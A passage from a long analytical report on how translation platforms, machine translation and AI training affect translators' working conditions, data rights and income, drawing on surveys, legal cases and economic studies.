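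Translators could also use the rules to their advantage. One Hour Translation paid the full rate for repeated text, so Lara looked for jobs she could finish quickly with translation software. Burawoy's machine operators did much the same when "making out".

### Subtitling against the clock

Moorkens considers digital Taylorism especially common in audiovisual translation. Suppose a streaming service wants German subtitles for a new episode on the day it receives the video. The episode has 600 subtitles, and a subtitler can translate about 50 an hour. Four subtitlers working at once could finish in three hours instead of the 12 that one would need, so the platform gives each 150 subtitles with the start and end times already set.

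In one scene a character says, "You said you'd turned off the gas before you left." The subtitle will be on screen for three seconds. If the service allows 17 characters a second, the German version can have no more than 51.

| German subtitle | Characters | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Du hast gesagt, du hättest das Gas abgedreht, bevor du gegangen bist. | 69 | Nothing |
| Du hast gesagt, du hättest das Gas abgedreht. | 45 | "before you left" |
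| Du hattest das Gas abgedreht, bevor du gingst. | 46 | "You said" |

An automatic check can reject the first version for its length, but it will accept the other two, and the better of those depends on the plot. If the character was lying about the gas, "you said" is essential. If the mystery turns on who was in the house, "before you left" may matter more. A subtitler who has seen the whole episode can decide, but one given only a quarter of it and three hours to finish will probably have to guess.

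Subtitlers had to count characters long before platforms existed, because viewers need time to read. The division of the episode and the speed at which everyone has to work are new. The example shows how these changes could make subtitles worse, but not how often they do.

### Two surveys in Turkey

For *Commercial Translation and Professional Translation Practitioners in the Era of Cognitive Capitalism*, Fırat (2019) surveyed 70 translators in Turkey who had recently done paid work through platforms. Sixty percent thought jobs allowed too little time to respond. Half spent considerable unpaid time looking for well-paid jobs, taking tests and checking clients. Sixty-one percent said clients could rate them, but only 19 percent said they could contest a rating through official channels.

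Among surveyed translators who explained why it was hard to take a holiday, 88 percent said they would miss chances to earn and 59 percent said being unresponsive would damage their online reputation. Translators do miss chances to earn when they take time off from platforms that give jobs to whoever responds first. Being unresponsive may also damage their reputation on some platforms, but the survey measured only what translators believed.

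*Translators in the platform economy*, a later survey by Fırat, Gough and Moorkens (2024), compared working conditions with the International Labour Organization's standards for "decent work", using six of the organization's indicators: earnings, hours, family life, health and safety, social security, and workers' representation. They surveyed 48 platform translators in Turkey in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with their own contacts and asking people to pass the questionnaire on.

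There were problems on all six indicators. Eighty-one percent earned no more than $500 a month from platforms. Sixty-five percent worked more than 48 hours a week at least occasionally, and 75 percent had experienced work-related stress in recent months. Ninety percent said platforms had not asked their opinion before changing the terms.

The platforms may not be the main cause of the hardship these figures describe. Forty percent of the respondents spent less than two days a week on platforms, which helps explain the low platform earnings. The questions about hours and stress covered all their work, and the survey had no comparison group of translators who did not use platforms. Turkey also had very high inflation at the time. Seventy-seven percent earned less from translation than the poverty line of about $1,500 a month, but that line was for a family of four, and most respondents had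 no dependants.

Platforms also differ greatly in pay and unpaid time. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates platforms' treatment of workers, noted in 2022 that Translated emailed offers to translators, so they did not have to search for work. According to Fairwork figures that Moorkens cites, unpaid tasks took up 3 percent of translators' time on Translated, compared with almost 20 percent on Rev, which sells transcripts and subtitles. The vast majority on Translated also earned more than their local minimum wage. Fırat, Gough and Moorkens report that eight of the nine platforms in Fairwork's study could not show that most of their workers earned the local minimum wage after costs. Translated therefore seems to have treated translators comparatively well, even though it has one of the most elaborate ranking systems.

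### Who is responsible for the choice?

Automated allocation also changes the work of project managers. Herbert, do Carmo and colleagues (2023), in *From responsibilities to responsibility*, studied a translation company of about 130 employees that was automating allocation in stages. Originally, managers chose a translator and emailed them. Under the new system, managers selected a group of suitable translators, and the first to accept got the job. The company then planned to have an algorithm rank the translators and contact them in order, without a manager.

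Eleven project managers, 18 in-house translators and nine freelancers answered a questionnaire in August 2021. Many liked their existing system. Six managers said it helped them find translators faster or more easily. Twelve of the in-house translators liked being able to manage their workload or choose projects, and one thought the system made translators feel less like robots.

They had more doubts about the next stage. Four managers did not want to lose their influence over who got work. Seven in-house translators did not want the algorithm to keep giving them the same kinds of text, since they wanted to learn new skills. One freelancer might work less for the company, because they prioritized clients who approached them personally.

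Respondents were also unsure who would be responsible if the system chose badly. One in-house translator said "you can always collectively blame the algorithm". Herbert and colleagues suggest that the company could also blame a translator who had not kept their profile up to date, because the ranking would depend on those profiles. None of the nine freelancers mentioned this duty, and four could not see how further automation would change their responsibilities. Freelancers could therefore lose work, or get the wrong work, because they did not know they had to update their profiles.

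The fully automated version was not yet running, so these were only expectations. The satisfied translators were also mostly employees, so they could enjoy choosing their own projects without losing a day's pay when someone else accepted one first.

### How much choice freelancers have

Unlike Schmidt, platform translators can decide when to work, and Gengo says they never have to accept a job. In Fırat's survey, 69 percent of respondents gave control and flexibility as a reason for using platforms, and 73 percent wanted to continue indefinitely. Rachel and Mina, translators interviewed in The Linguist, pointed out that people who dislike platforms do not have to join them. All the interviewees had relevant degrees, and the interviewer found that they had career plans, despite having expected them to have little interest in the profession.

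Translators can log off at any time and turn down jobs, which is a strong objection to any claim that platforms control them as completely as Taylor controlled Schmidt. But ratings and deadlines narrow that choice. When a translator logs off, the jobs go to people who stay online, and one platform suspended Lara's account more than once for inactivity. Newcomers need ratings to get better jobs, which makes it harder to turn down tiny ones. Moving to another platform may mean starting again, since 63 percent of Fırat's respondents could not export their work history and ratings.

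When the platform provides the editing software, freelancers who accept a job must also use the platform's tools, so they can choose their jobs but have little freedom in how they do them.

The pressure also depends on how much a translator needs the income. Fifty-one percent of Fırat's respondents relied on platforms as their main source of income for basic needs, while 22 percent called the money nice to have. The second group can ignore a bad offer or a low rating much more easily.

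### Taylorism or uberisation?

Fırat describes these changes as the "uberisation" of translation, after the taxi company Uber. The term refers to a business model in which a platform matches customers with independent contractors, who compete for work and bear much of the risk.

Fırat's term "uberisation" is mainly about how people get work, while digital Taylorism is about how they do it. A freelancer who finds a job on a marketplace and translates the whole pump manual with their own software may have an uberised job that is not Taylorised. An employee who receives isolated segments and has to meet an hourly target is Taylorised but not uberised. Gengo's race for jobs fits uberisation better, wxrks' scoring of every segment is closer to Taylorism, and the subtitling example combines the two.

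Translation platforms differ from Uber in three ways. Uber deals directly with the passenger, but 67 percent of Fırat's respondents worked mostly for agencies on the platforms, which put a second company between them and the customer. Uber drivers compete with others in the same city, whereas translators may compete with people in countries where living costs are much lower. And passengers rarely care which driver they get, but a pump manufacturer may want a translator who already knows its products. Gengo's lists of preferred translators allow for this and make the translators on them less interchangeable.

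### How common platform work is

Fırat, Gough and Moorkens cite a 2020 survey by the market research company CSA Research, in which 89 percent of about 7,000 freelancers regularly used platforms, five each on average. The survey defined platforms very broadly, including online translation programs and the portals through which agencies deal with their freelancers. A translator who used a portal every week would therefore count as a platform user even if every job came from a project manager who knew their work.

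Registration figures are even less useful. The company Translated reports having 805,399 vetted translators, more than twice the 2012 estimate of 330,000 for the whole profession. Many must work only occasionally or not at all, and the same person can register on several platforms.

Garcia had difficulty establishing how much translation went through online marketplaces in 2016, and the share that software allocates without a manager deciding is still unknown. Most freelancers probably use some kind of platform, but far fewer may depend on one that decides which jobs they can get.

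## How translators' output becomes someone else's data

When the freelancer adds *mindestens* to the pump instruction and confirms the segment, the agency keeps the English sentence and its corrected German version. It can use the pair to claim a match discount next year, train an MT system on it, or sell it with millions of others, and the freelancer rarely has a say.

### Four ways to collect translations

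In the early 1990s, translation memory mostly helped the translators who had bought the software, because they could work faster. Once it became common, larger clients began to demand discounts for text that matched stored translations. *Research Questions and a Proposal for the Future Governance of Translation Data* (Moorkens and Lewis, 2019) describes this shift and reports that freelancers customarily deliver the memory file with the translation, whether or not the contract mentions it. By 2009, companies could buy, sell and license these files as separate assets (Smith, 2009).

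Standard file formats can record who translated each segment, but agencies usually remove this information before they reuse a translation memory or return it to a client. Developers of neural MT then break the sentences into words or smaller pieces, after which nobody can find one translator's contribution in the finished system.

Masaru Yamada, a translation scholar at Rikkyo University in Japan, objects to treating all this as a single conflict between translators and AI companies. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, divides the supply of data into four stages and argues that they need different remedies. Applied to the pump manual, they look like this:

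| Stage | What happens to the manual | Yamada's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Translator to agency | The freelancer delivers the translation and the memory, and the contract transfers the rights | Organising by translators, as in a trade union |
| Agency to platform | The agency trains its own MT system on its memories, or sells them | Rules for how companies govern the data |
| Web to model developer | The manufacturer publishes both versions online, and a developer's software collects and pairs them | Copyright reform |
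| Post-editing | The freelancer corrects next year's machine draft, and the agency keeps the draft and the correction | None specific to this stage, which Yamada treats as a problem of unpaid labour |

Separating the stages is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing at another. If the freelancer gets the agency to accept a clause forbidding it to train MT on the manual, that clause does not bind a developer who finds the English and German versions on the manufacturer's website. Large public collections of paired text, such as OPUS and ParaCrawl, draw on official documents, subtitles and volunteer translations, and the translators have no contract with the developers who use their work.

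Yamada's scheme is least complete for post-editing, which may produce the most informative data. A translation memory records the freelancer's choice of *Abdeckung*, while a post-editing record also contains the machine's *Deckel*, so a developer can see both the error and the correction. Agencies still pay less per word for post-editing than for translation.

### Who owns a translation memory?

A translation memory contains sentences, but it is also a database, and the law treats the two separately.

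Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a translation can have its own copyright, subject to the original author's rights. Countries differ on how original the translation has to be. A translated novel should easily meet the test, but a German translation of "Close the inlet valve before starting the pump" might not. TAUS, a company that sells language data, argued in *Language Data Ownership and Copyright in Translation* (2020) that copyright covers a single segment only if it is recognisably its author's creation. TAUS has a commercial interest in that view, but it is plausible for most sentences in a manual.

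The database may have a separate owner. In France and Germany, its creator can claim copyright if there was enough originality in "segmenting and aligning the data", according to Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues in *Translation Resources and Translator Disempowerment*. A freelancer's claim on this basis seems weak, because the software does most of the segmenting and aligning by rules someone else chose.

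EU law also gives 15 years' protection to anyone who has made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. A freelancer who has built up a personal translation memory over many years might qualify, as might an agency that has paid for thousands of translations, had them checked and maintained the files.

Ownership also depends on national law. Under Spanish law, as Marcos (2001) interprets it in *Un enfocament jurídic de les memòries de traducció*, a translation memory belongs to the translator who created it, though the translator needs a contract to protect that right. In the United States, according to Smith (2012), a commissioned translation can count as "work made for hire", which makes the customer its legal author. The EU has no equivalent rule, so freelancers and agencies have to settle ownership by contract.

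Most agency contracts give ownership of translation data, and the right to reuse it, to the agency or its client. When a contract doesn't cover ownership, the parties usually follow custom. Moorkens and Lewis knew of no court case that had tested who owns translation data, and Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, still describe translators' copyright claims as untested. A freelancer has little reason to bring the first case, because they could lose a regular client and win only the rights to a few thousand sentences.

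Translators also have reasons to accept the custom. Many keep copies of the files they deliver, and those who share a memory benefit from each other's sentences. Matches are rare between unrelated subjects, so people who translate pump manuals mostly help others who do the same. But an MT system trained on those memories can serve clients in other fields, including clients who would never hire a translator. Agencies and clients have extended a custom that developed for shared memories to MT training, which translators have less reason to welcome.

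### What the law lets developers do

Copyright protects a translator's sentences but not their style, habits or feel for terminology, which Yamada points out a model can learn. Japanese law makes this especially easy, because it generally allows developers to analyse a work if nobody is reading it for its content. Yamada calls this "appropriation without consumption". Rights holders have no statutory way to opt out, and developers do not have to disclose what they used.

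The EU allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, said in an opinion on a case concerning a Hungarian news publisher and Google that this exception usually covers AI training, as reported in KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). However, developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources. The court does not have to follow such opinions, but it often does.

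In the United States, two federal judges ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. But in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's editorial summaries. Yamada expects the outcome of further cases to remain uncertain.

An opt-out is of little use to most commercial translators, because only the rights holder can exercise it. If a freelancer who translated a pump manual has transferred the copyright, the decision belongs to the agency or the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not object to the manual being used to improve a chatbot's German.

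### Lawsuits and contracts since 2025

Some book translators have a claim to part of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Authors sued the company, which develops the Claude models and had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. The judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates rights holders for piracy and does not establish that developers have to pay for training.

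Translators can claim money from the settlement only if their contract entitles them to royalties, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025), so those who received only a lump sum get nothing. The settlement also excludes books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which rules out many foreign editions.

In *Translations in the Anthropic Settlement*, the novelist Courtney Milan gives an example of how settlement money reaches a translator. The eligible book is the Spanish translation of one of Milan's novels, and its registered author is the translator, Angeles Aragon Lopez. Under the default split, the publisher would get half, and the novelist and translator a quarter each. Milan published the translation independently and chose to split the whole sum equally with Aragon Lopez.

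The Authors Guild put the first payment on undisputed claims, due in November 2026, at $2,203.56 per book, about 70 percent of the expected total. A quarter of that payment is about $551. That is a welcome sum for one book, but the translator of the pump manual, who was paid by the word, receives none of it.

The American Literary Translators Association (ALTA) announced in November 2026 that it had joined 11 other organisations in a brief supporting the authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The organisations argue that AI could turn literary translators into "primarily editors of large language model outputs". This resembles the critics' charge of deskilling, but the organisations use it as evidence that AI damages the market for human work.

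For subtitlers and dubbing translators, contracts may matter more than lawsuits. AVÜ, a German association of audiovisual translators, commissioned a legal opinion on the clauses its members have to sign. According to the description of the Frankfurter Buchmesse event *Unterschreiben oder verlieren* ("Sign or lose out"), the opinion finds that large commissioning companies now demand sweeping transfers of rights and that existing rules offer translators little protection.

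### Are managers collecting translators' knowledge?

Baumgarten and Bourgadel compare machine translation to Taylor's gathering of workers' knowledge, and the comparison fits agencies well. For the 10,000-word manual priced earlier, the agency used past translations to cut the freelancer's pay by €330. An agency that trains an MT system on its translation memories can go further and turn new translation work into post-editing. The translators whose sentences trained the system have then helped reduce the need for their own work.

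It fits the developers of large language models less well, because they don't manage translators. They may take business from the agencies that do, since a manufacturer can now upload its manual to a chatbot instead of hiring an agency. Freelancers, agencies and clients can all use the resulting systems, so no one has the monopoly of knowledge that Braverman described, and translators still have their skill, though it is less scarce.

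Who benefits also depends on who controls the model. Yamada distinguishes commercial models from open ones such as No Language Left Behind and OPUS-MT, which anyone can download, including aid organisations and speakers of less widely used languages. A translator might reasonably be glad to contribute to open models and still resent working unpaid for commercial ones.

### What is one translator's contribution worth?

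Even if developers owe translators something, the sum for each person could be very small. In March 2024, TAUS advertised a collection of almost 7.4 billion words in 483 language pairs. A translator who produces 2,500 words a day, 220 days a year, for 20 years translates 11 million words, or about 0.15 percent of that total. If a buyer paid €1 million for the collection and all the money went to translators, this translator's share for 20 years of work would be about €1,500.

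The share is larger within one language pair. The TAUS collection averages about 15 million words per pair, so one career's output would equal nearly three-quarters of an average pair. English and German presumably have far more than the average, and rarer combinations far less. A single translator's work could therefore matter a great deal to a system for a small language or a narrow specialism, though it hardly matters to one for general German.

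Another reply is that clients have already paid for the work. This is persuasive when both sides could foresee the reuse, as with match discounts. It is less persuasive in the case of a translator who delivered a translation memory in 2005 and could not have priced in its value for training a neural system. According to Yamada, buyers who feel they own the work treat the original fee as covering a long list of future rights. But buyers commonly find new uses for things they have bought, and translators who sign a contract today know that AI training is possible but have difficulty getting a better price for it.

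The strongest reply is that large language models learn mainly from ordinary text in each language, whereas earlier MT systems depended directly on paired translations. Moorkens and Jannet report that the newer models' ability to translate appears to emerge from connections they form internally between languages. Yamada accepts that translations are not the main training material, but cites research from 2025 in which relatively small amounts of paired text improved multilingual models, provided that the developers filtered out bad translations. Developers may therefore need a limited supply of good translations more than they need translators' entire past output.

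Yamada also thinks translators' new work is becoming more valuable. Models that train repeatedly on AI-generated text get worse and lose rare expressions first, so developers need fresh human writing. The market evidence for this is mixed. TAUS was selling its collection at more than 95 percent off, which suggests that bulk translation data was not scarce in 2024. Much of what agencies now collect is also post-edited and keeps a lot of the machine's wording. Developers who want human variety would get more of it from translations written from scratch.

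### Proposals for sharing control and money

Individual royalties seem unworkable if nobody can trace each translator's contribution. Moorkens and Lewis proposed a digital commons instead, a shared pool of translations that translators would own and manage together. They drew on Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. Members could have different rights, from viewing and adding data to removing their own work, running the pool and selling access to it. Large companies would pay the community to use the data.

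Moorkens and Lewis argue that buyers would gain too, because they will struggle to get reliable translations if poor conditions drive translators out. They acknowledge serious obstacles, as translators are scattered across many countries, somebody has to finance the pool before it earns anything, and companies already control the large existing collections. They suggest that the International Federation of Translators could start the process. Since 2019, the case for the commons has become harder to make, because language models depend less on paired translations. A pool of carefully checked medical or legal texts would probably attract more buyers than one covering everything.

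Moorkens, Lewis and colleagues earlier proposed labelling each segment so that translators could, for example, permit its reuse in a translation memory but forbid MT training. Yamada similarly wants machine-readable opt-outs, along with contract clauses that specify consent and payment for training. Both depend on the agency keeping the labels and on the translator being able to refuse a contract without them.

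Yamada also suggests a data trust, which would license translations and corrections collectively and distribute the income, as collecting societies do for musicians. This would avoid thousands of separate negotiations, but the trust could license only rights that its members still had. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same problem for authors generally, because licence fees go to rights holders, who are not necessarily the people who created the work. The Amsterdam paper considers AI levies and residual rights, which would entitle creators to payment even after they had transferred their copyright.

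A levy would suit commercial translators better than licensing, because nobody would have to prove that a particular translated sentence had been used to train a particular model. Its administrators would still have to decide who counts as a translator and how to divide the money. They could pay by words translated, which would favour people who post-edit quickly, or by years in the profession, which would give a part-time translator as much as a full-time one.

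## What has happened to demand and income

If a pump manufacturer uses a chatbot instead of an agency, the freelancer who translated last year's manual loses that work. The loss will not show up in research on how agencies organise translation. The best evidence of such losses comes from economists who compare places, languages or occupations that machine translation affected to different degrees.

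### Translators' jobs in the United States

Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford University, examined 695 local labour markets in the US after Google Translate came out as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used it more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news item about the study, reports that even a slight increase in use was associated with a 0.71 percent drop in translators' job growth, and that the total shortfall was about 28,000 positions. Many of these were probably jobs that employers never created, since the effect was on growth.

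Areas that use Google Translate heavily may differ from others in ways that also affect translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore checked their result with an instrumental variable, something that influences how much people use MT but has no other effect on translators' employment. If places that use more MT for this reason alone also have fewer translator jobs, MT is probably the cause. Researchers can argue that an instrument has no other effect, but they cannot prove it.

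Comparing local labour markets works better for studying employees than freelancers, who often work for clients far away. If a company in Ohio starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses work may live in Oregon or Spain. The comparison would miss that loss or count it in the wrong place.

*How AI has de-skilled translation*, on the Financial Times's Chinese site (FT中文网), reports overall figures that fit the same pattern. Growth in the number of interpreters and translators slowed to almost nothing around 2010. At about the same time, their pay began to fall relative to the economy-wide average, and more recently the number of translators has fallen too. The timing is only suggestive, since 2010 also followed a financial crisis.

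As late as 2021, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected rapid growth in demand for translators, citing demographic trends and the limitations of machine translation, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Many of those limitations have since disappeared.

### Online marketplaces

Marketplaces such as Upwork record freelancers' jobs as they happen, so researchers can track changes after a new tool is released. They usually compare a more exposed group with a less exposed one, before and after the release, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, translators might go from ten jobs a month to eight, while designers go from ten to nine. If translators would also have gone to nine without the tool, then the tool reduced their jobs by one in nine, or 11 percent.

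*AI and Jobs* (2023) measures ChatGPT's effect on freelance translators, with freelancers in construction design as the comparison group. In a matched sample of 2,276 workers, the number of translation and localisation jobs they accepted fell by an average of 9.0 percent after ChatGPT's release. Such jobs also made up a smaller share of their work, so some translators may have turned to other services.

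This is an early estimate, made within a year of ChatGPT's release. It counts jobs, so it doesn't show whether the remaining ones were bigger or better paid. It also assumes that translators and construction designers would have fared alike without ChatGPT. If building work declined at the same time, the true effect on translators was larger than 9 percent.

Another study, from 2023, compared language pairs on an online marketplace. Google Translate became available for different pairs at different times, so the pairs that did not yet have it could serve as the comparison group. According to the survey *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the number of transactions for "analytic" (regular) translations fell by 13 to 20 percent. This is a closer comparison than one between translators and designers, but Google may have started with the most widely used languages,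 where the market could have been changing for other reasons.

The three studies use different measures, so their percentages can't be read as a trend, but their results all go in the same direction. All three concern tools much weaker than those of 2026, so the loss of routine work has probably grown since.

### What translators and agencies report

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) has covered business conditions since 2013. Trade associations run it together with a university network and a European Commission group. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) received replies from 654 independent professionals and 179 language companies, and 88 percent of the companies had revenue below €5 million.

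A year earlier, a net 31 percent of companies and 12 percent of freelancers had expected their business to grow. But in 2024 revenue fell at half of the companies, by an average of 19 percent, and rose at only 18 percent of them, by an average of 16 percent. If the rest stayed level, the average company's revenue fell by 6 to 7 percent. On a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase), activity scored −0.31 for freelancers and −0.40 for companies. Prices started to fall in 2023 and fell more visibly in 2024.

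Post-editing rose by seven percentage points to 27 percent of the companies' revenue. Human translation also rose, by five points to 37 percent, so post-editing was not simply replacing it. Part of the change may come from a different mix of respondents, since companies with revenue of €1 million to €5 million fell from 36 percent of those in the 2024 edition to 26 percent in 2025. Manufacturing, the sector of the pump manual, fell from 9 to 4 percent of freelancers' client sectors. ELIS Research attributes only part of this drop to the technical categories it had added to the questionnaire.

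Most companies did not expect a quick recovery. Seventy-seven percent of them blamed structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology and the way clients now buy translation.

The 2026 edition describes a gradual but uneven move "from pure production to a broader spectrum of language-related services", according to *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (CIOL, 2026), a conference presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), which compares the European results with its own, notes that European translators again reported less work, but that business in entertainment, arts and culture increased.

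Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Many translators reported losing work, and clients often insisted on AI tools. Forty-four percent of respondents had mixed feelings about AI, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative.

Several surveys have asked translators whether they might leave:

| Survey | Result |
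|---|---|
| France, 2022 | 9% were considering a career change, and another 15% planned to make translation a smaller part of their work |
| Europe, ELIS 2025 | 23% of freelancers were considering giving up freelance work |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 66% expected to stay for at least five years, and the rest were less certain |
| Quebec, late 2025 | 29% were thinking of leaving because of AI, and 18% were undecided |

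The French and British figures are as Bowker and Rodrigues report them. The difference between 9 and 29 percent may not reflect a rise, because the survey questions differ. The Quebec survey asked specifically about leaving because of AI, while a European freelancer who gives up freelancing might take a salaried translation job. People who think of leaving also often stay.

The best-known figure comes from a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, which found that 36 percent of translators had lost work to generative AI. The union ran the survey in January 2024, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), so the figure does not describe conditions in 2026. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reported that 43 percent of translators said AI had reduced their income and 77 percent expected it to hurt their future income.

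The union received 787 responses, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, but these included novelists, journalists, illustrators and scriptwriters. If 100 of the respondents were translators, sampling error alone could move the 36 percent figure by about nine points in either direction. Members of an authors' union are also more likely to translate books than technical manuals.

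### Who answers and who has left

People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 translators have lost work. If half of these 300 respond, but only a fifth of the other 700 do, the researchers will get 150 replies from people who have lost work and 140 from people who haven't. They will report that 52 percent have lost work, when the true figure is 30 percent.

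Translators who have already left the profession bias the result in the other direction. If 200 of the 300 who lost work find other jobs before the survey, only 100 of the remaining 800 translators have lost work, and even a survey that reached all of them would put the figure at 12.5 percent. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing how many people left.

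Both problems probably affect the surveys of translators. In Quebec, about 2,750 association members received an invitation, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Almost half of those who described their background had at least 21 years' experience. In ELIS 2025, 70 percent of the freelancers belonged to an association, and people under 30 were very poorly represented. Young people who wanted to translate but never found enough work are missing from both surveys.

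Asking the same questions every year makes the answers easier to compare if the same kinds of people reply each time, but ELIS Research warns that a general mood can still affect the answers. Companies in the 2025 edition said their profitability had fallen, yet their gross margins on translation were stable at 38 percent. Both could be true, because gross margin leaves out rent and office salaries, which take up a larger share of revenue when revenue falls. Pessimistic owners may also have overstated the decline.

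Opinion is mixed, even among freelancers. In an informal CIOL poll about prospects for 2026, 42 percent of respondents were pessimistic, while most were optimistic or neutral. The pessimists complained of falling volumes of work and pressure on rates.

Together, the surveys are good evidence that many translators have less work and lower income than before, but they do not reliably show how many, because translators chose whether to reply. The economists' studies avoid this problem and also found falling demand, so the survey answers are unlikely to reflect only low morale.

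### A growing market and shrinking work

Estimates of market size seem to contradict this. The research firm Mordor Intelligence values the global language services market at about $71.8 billion in 2025 and expects it to exceed $93 billion by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Why Europe's AI translation boom still needs a human in the loop* (2026). That would be growth of about 5 percent a year. The combined revenue of companies in the latest index from Slator, a trade news service, rose 8.2 percent to $10.3 billion, according to LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026). Revenue fell at 22.9 percent of these companies.

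But these are companies' revenues, and a company can earn more from software while paying translators less. Large companies also grow by buying smaller ones, which adds to their revenue without creating work. According to ELIS Research, larger companies in Slator's previous index had flat growth once acquisitions were left out, while more of the small ones were shrinking.

Headcounts can also be misleading. China has about 6.867 million people working in translation, 0.9 percent more than a year before, according to the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗* ("AI is taking translators' livelihoods"). That is about twenty times the 2012 estimate for the whole world, so the two figures must count different kinds of people. Although the Chinese headcount grew, the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, advised against too much pessimism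 because the official figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. But those companies' revenue does little for translators unless the companies employ them.

Peng also gave figures for how Chinese companies deliver translation. Technology alone handles nearly 30 percent of tasks, and people post-edit MT in about 40 percent. Suppose that people translate the remaining 30 percent from scratch, that all tasks are the same size, and that post-editing is 1.67 times as fast as translating, the break-even speed for the average Belgian rates. The hours of human work, as a proportion of what translating everything from scratch would take, are then:

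(0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.54

In that case, the volume of translation would have to grow by 85 percent to keep translators as busy as before. This calculation assumes that people would otherwise have translated the 30 percent that technology now handles alone. If most of that is reviews and support pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate, translators have lost much less work.

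Demand from public employers is mixed. Canada's Translation Bureau, which Bowker and Rodrigues call the major employer of Canadian translators, plans to cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030. But EU institutions were looking for new English translators in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026). The newspaper expects the institutions to struggle to recruit them, because Ireland has the lowest proportion of secondary school students taking two or more foreign languages. Some good jobs therefore remain, but a shortage of suitable candidates does not mean that demand is rising generally.

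### Fewer jobs or worse jobs?

When a translator loses a client to a chatbot, the job disappears rather than becoming less skilled. Critics of digital Taylorism mostly discuss the translators who still have work. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), for example, argues that reducing translation to "fixing" a machine's draft helps companies justify hiring people on more casual terms.

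Deskilling can lead to replacement if an agency uses post-editors' corrections to improve its MT until only the doubtful segments need a person. But the economists' evidence points to a more direct route, since Google Translate and ChatGPT were available to the public and clients could use them without an agency reorganising anyone's work. The fall in demand in these studies could therefore have happened even if every translator had kept full control of their workflow, though splitting up the work may have made some losses worse.

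Post-editing also makes up less of translators' work than some accounts imply. Bowker and Rodrigues report that it averaged 23.5 percent of translators' work in the British survey by Akiko Sakamoto and colleagues. Almost two-thirds of respondents said it was less than a quarter of their work, while nearly a fifth said it was more than half. By contrast, the agencies and freelancers in ELIS 2025 used MT in more than half of their professional translation work. The gap suggests that many translators choose to use MT on jobs that clients still buy as ordinary translation.

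Losing volume can reduce a freelancer's income more than a lower rate does. For example, a freelancer who translates 40,000 words a month at 10 cents a word earns €4,000. If clients turn half of this work into post-editing at 6 cents, monthly income falls to €3,200, but the work takes less time. If half of the work disappears, income falls to €2,000, and the freelancer has to find other work to earn anything from the freed time. Lower rates and lost volume often occur together, and the freelancers in ELIS 2025 complained of both.

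The larger problem for translators of routine texts in widely used languages now seems to be a fall in the number of jobs. The critics' concerns about how agencies organise and price work may matter more to translators who still have plenty of it. Moorkens and colleagues describe a similar polarisation, in which the lower-value parts of the market are under threat while technology-related language jobs are doing quite well.

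The decline may be hardest on people at the start of their careers, since new translators traditionally learned on simple, general texts. Bowker and Rodrigues asked how AI had affected translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 who could supervise, 13 were no longer willing, ten were less willing, 18 were as willing as before and seven were more willing. The sample is too small to say much about the whole profession, but if experienced translators stop training newcomers, fewer people will be able to find the mistakes that good MT still makes.

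### Moving into AI data work

Some of the lost work could return in another form. Developers need people who know two languages well to write examples, compare translations and mark errors. The 13 professionals who spent more than six minutes on each segment in Popov and colleagues' experiment were doing this kind of work.

Data services were among the sources of the strongest revenue gains at the top 100 language companies in 2024, according to LocReport's *2026 Annual Global Market Report* (2026), which cites the research firm Nimdzi. But among the mostly small companies in ELIS 2025, language data services had never been important and did extremely poorly in 2024. The large companies may have taken most of the business, since an AI developer that needs 50 languages at once will find it easier to deal with one big supplier.

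Revenue from data services also doesn't show how many translators do the work or what they earn from it. CIOL's list of growing roles for linguists includes cultural advice, terminology, project management and managing the risks of language errors, but not labelling data for AI. The Quebec survey asked translators whether they were expanding their services and gave twelve examples, including copywriting and consulting, but none was AI evaluation or data work, so translators who had moved into it had no obvious way to report it.

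Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that in-house translators may have a better chance than freelancers of moving into jobs such as data curation, because their employer may need someone to introduce the new technology. Freelancers can apply for the same kind of work, but they have no employer to transfer them when translation work runs out.

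## Why freelancers have little bargaining power, and how they have responded

Bargaining power depends largely on what each side would lose without a deal. Suppose an agency offers 6 cents a word for post-editing the pump manual and the freelancer asks for 8, a difference of €200 on 10,000 words. If they fail to agree, the freelancer loses a €600 job, while the agency loses the time a project manager needs to find someone else. Several features of the trade keep the agency's loss small.

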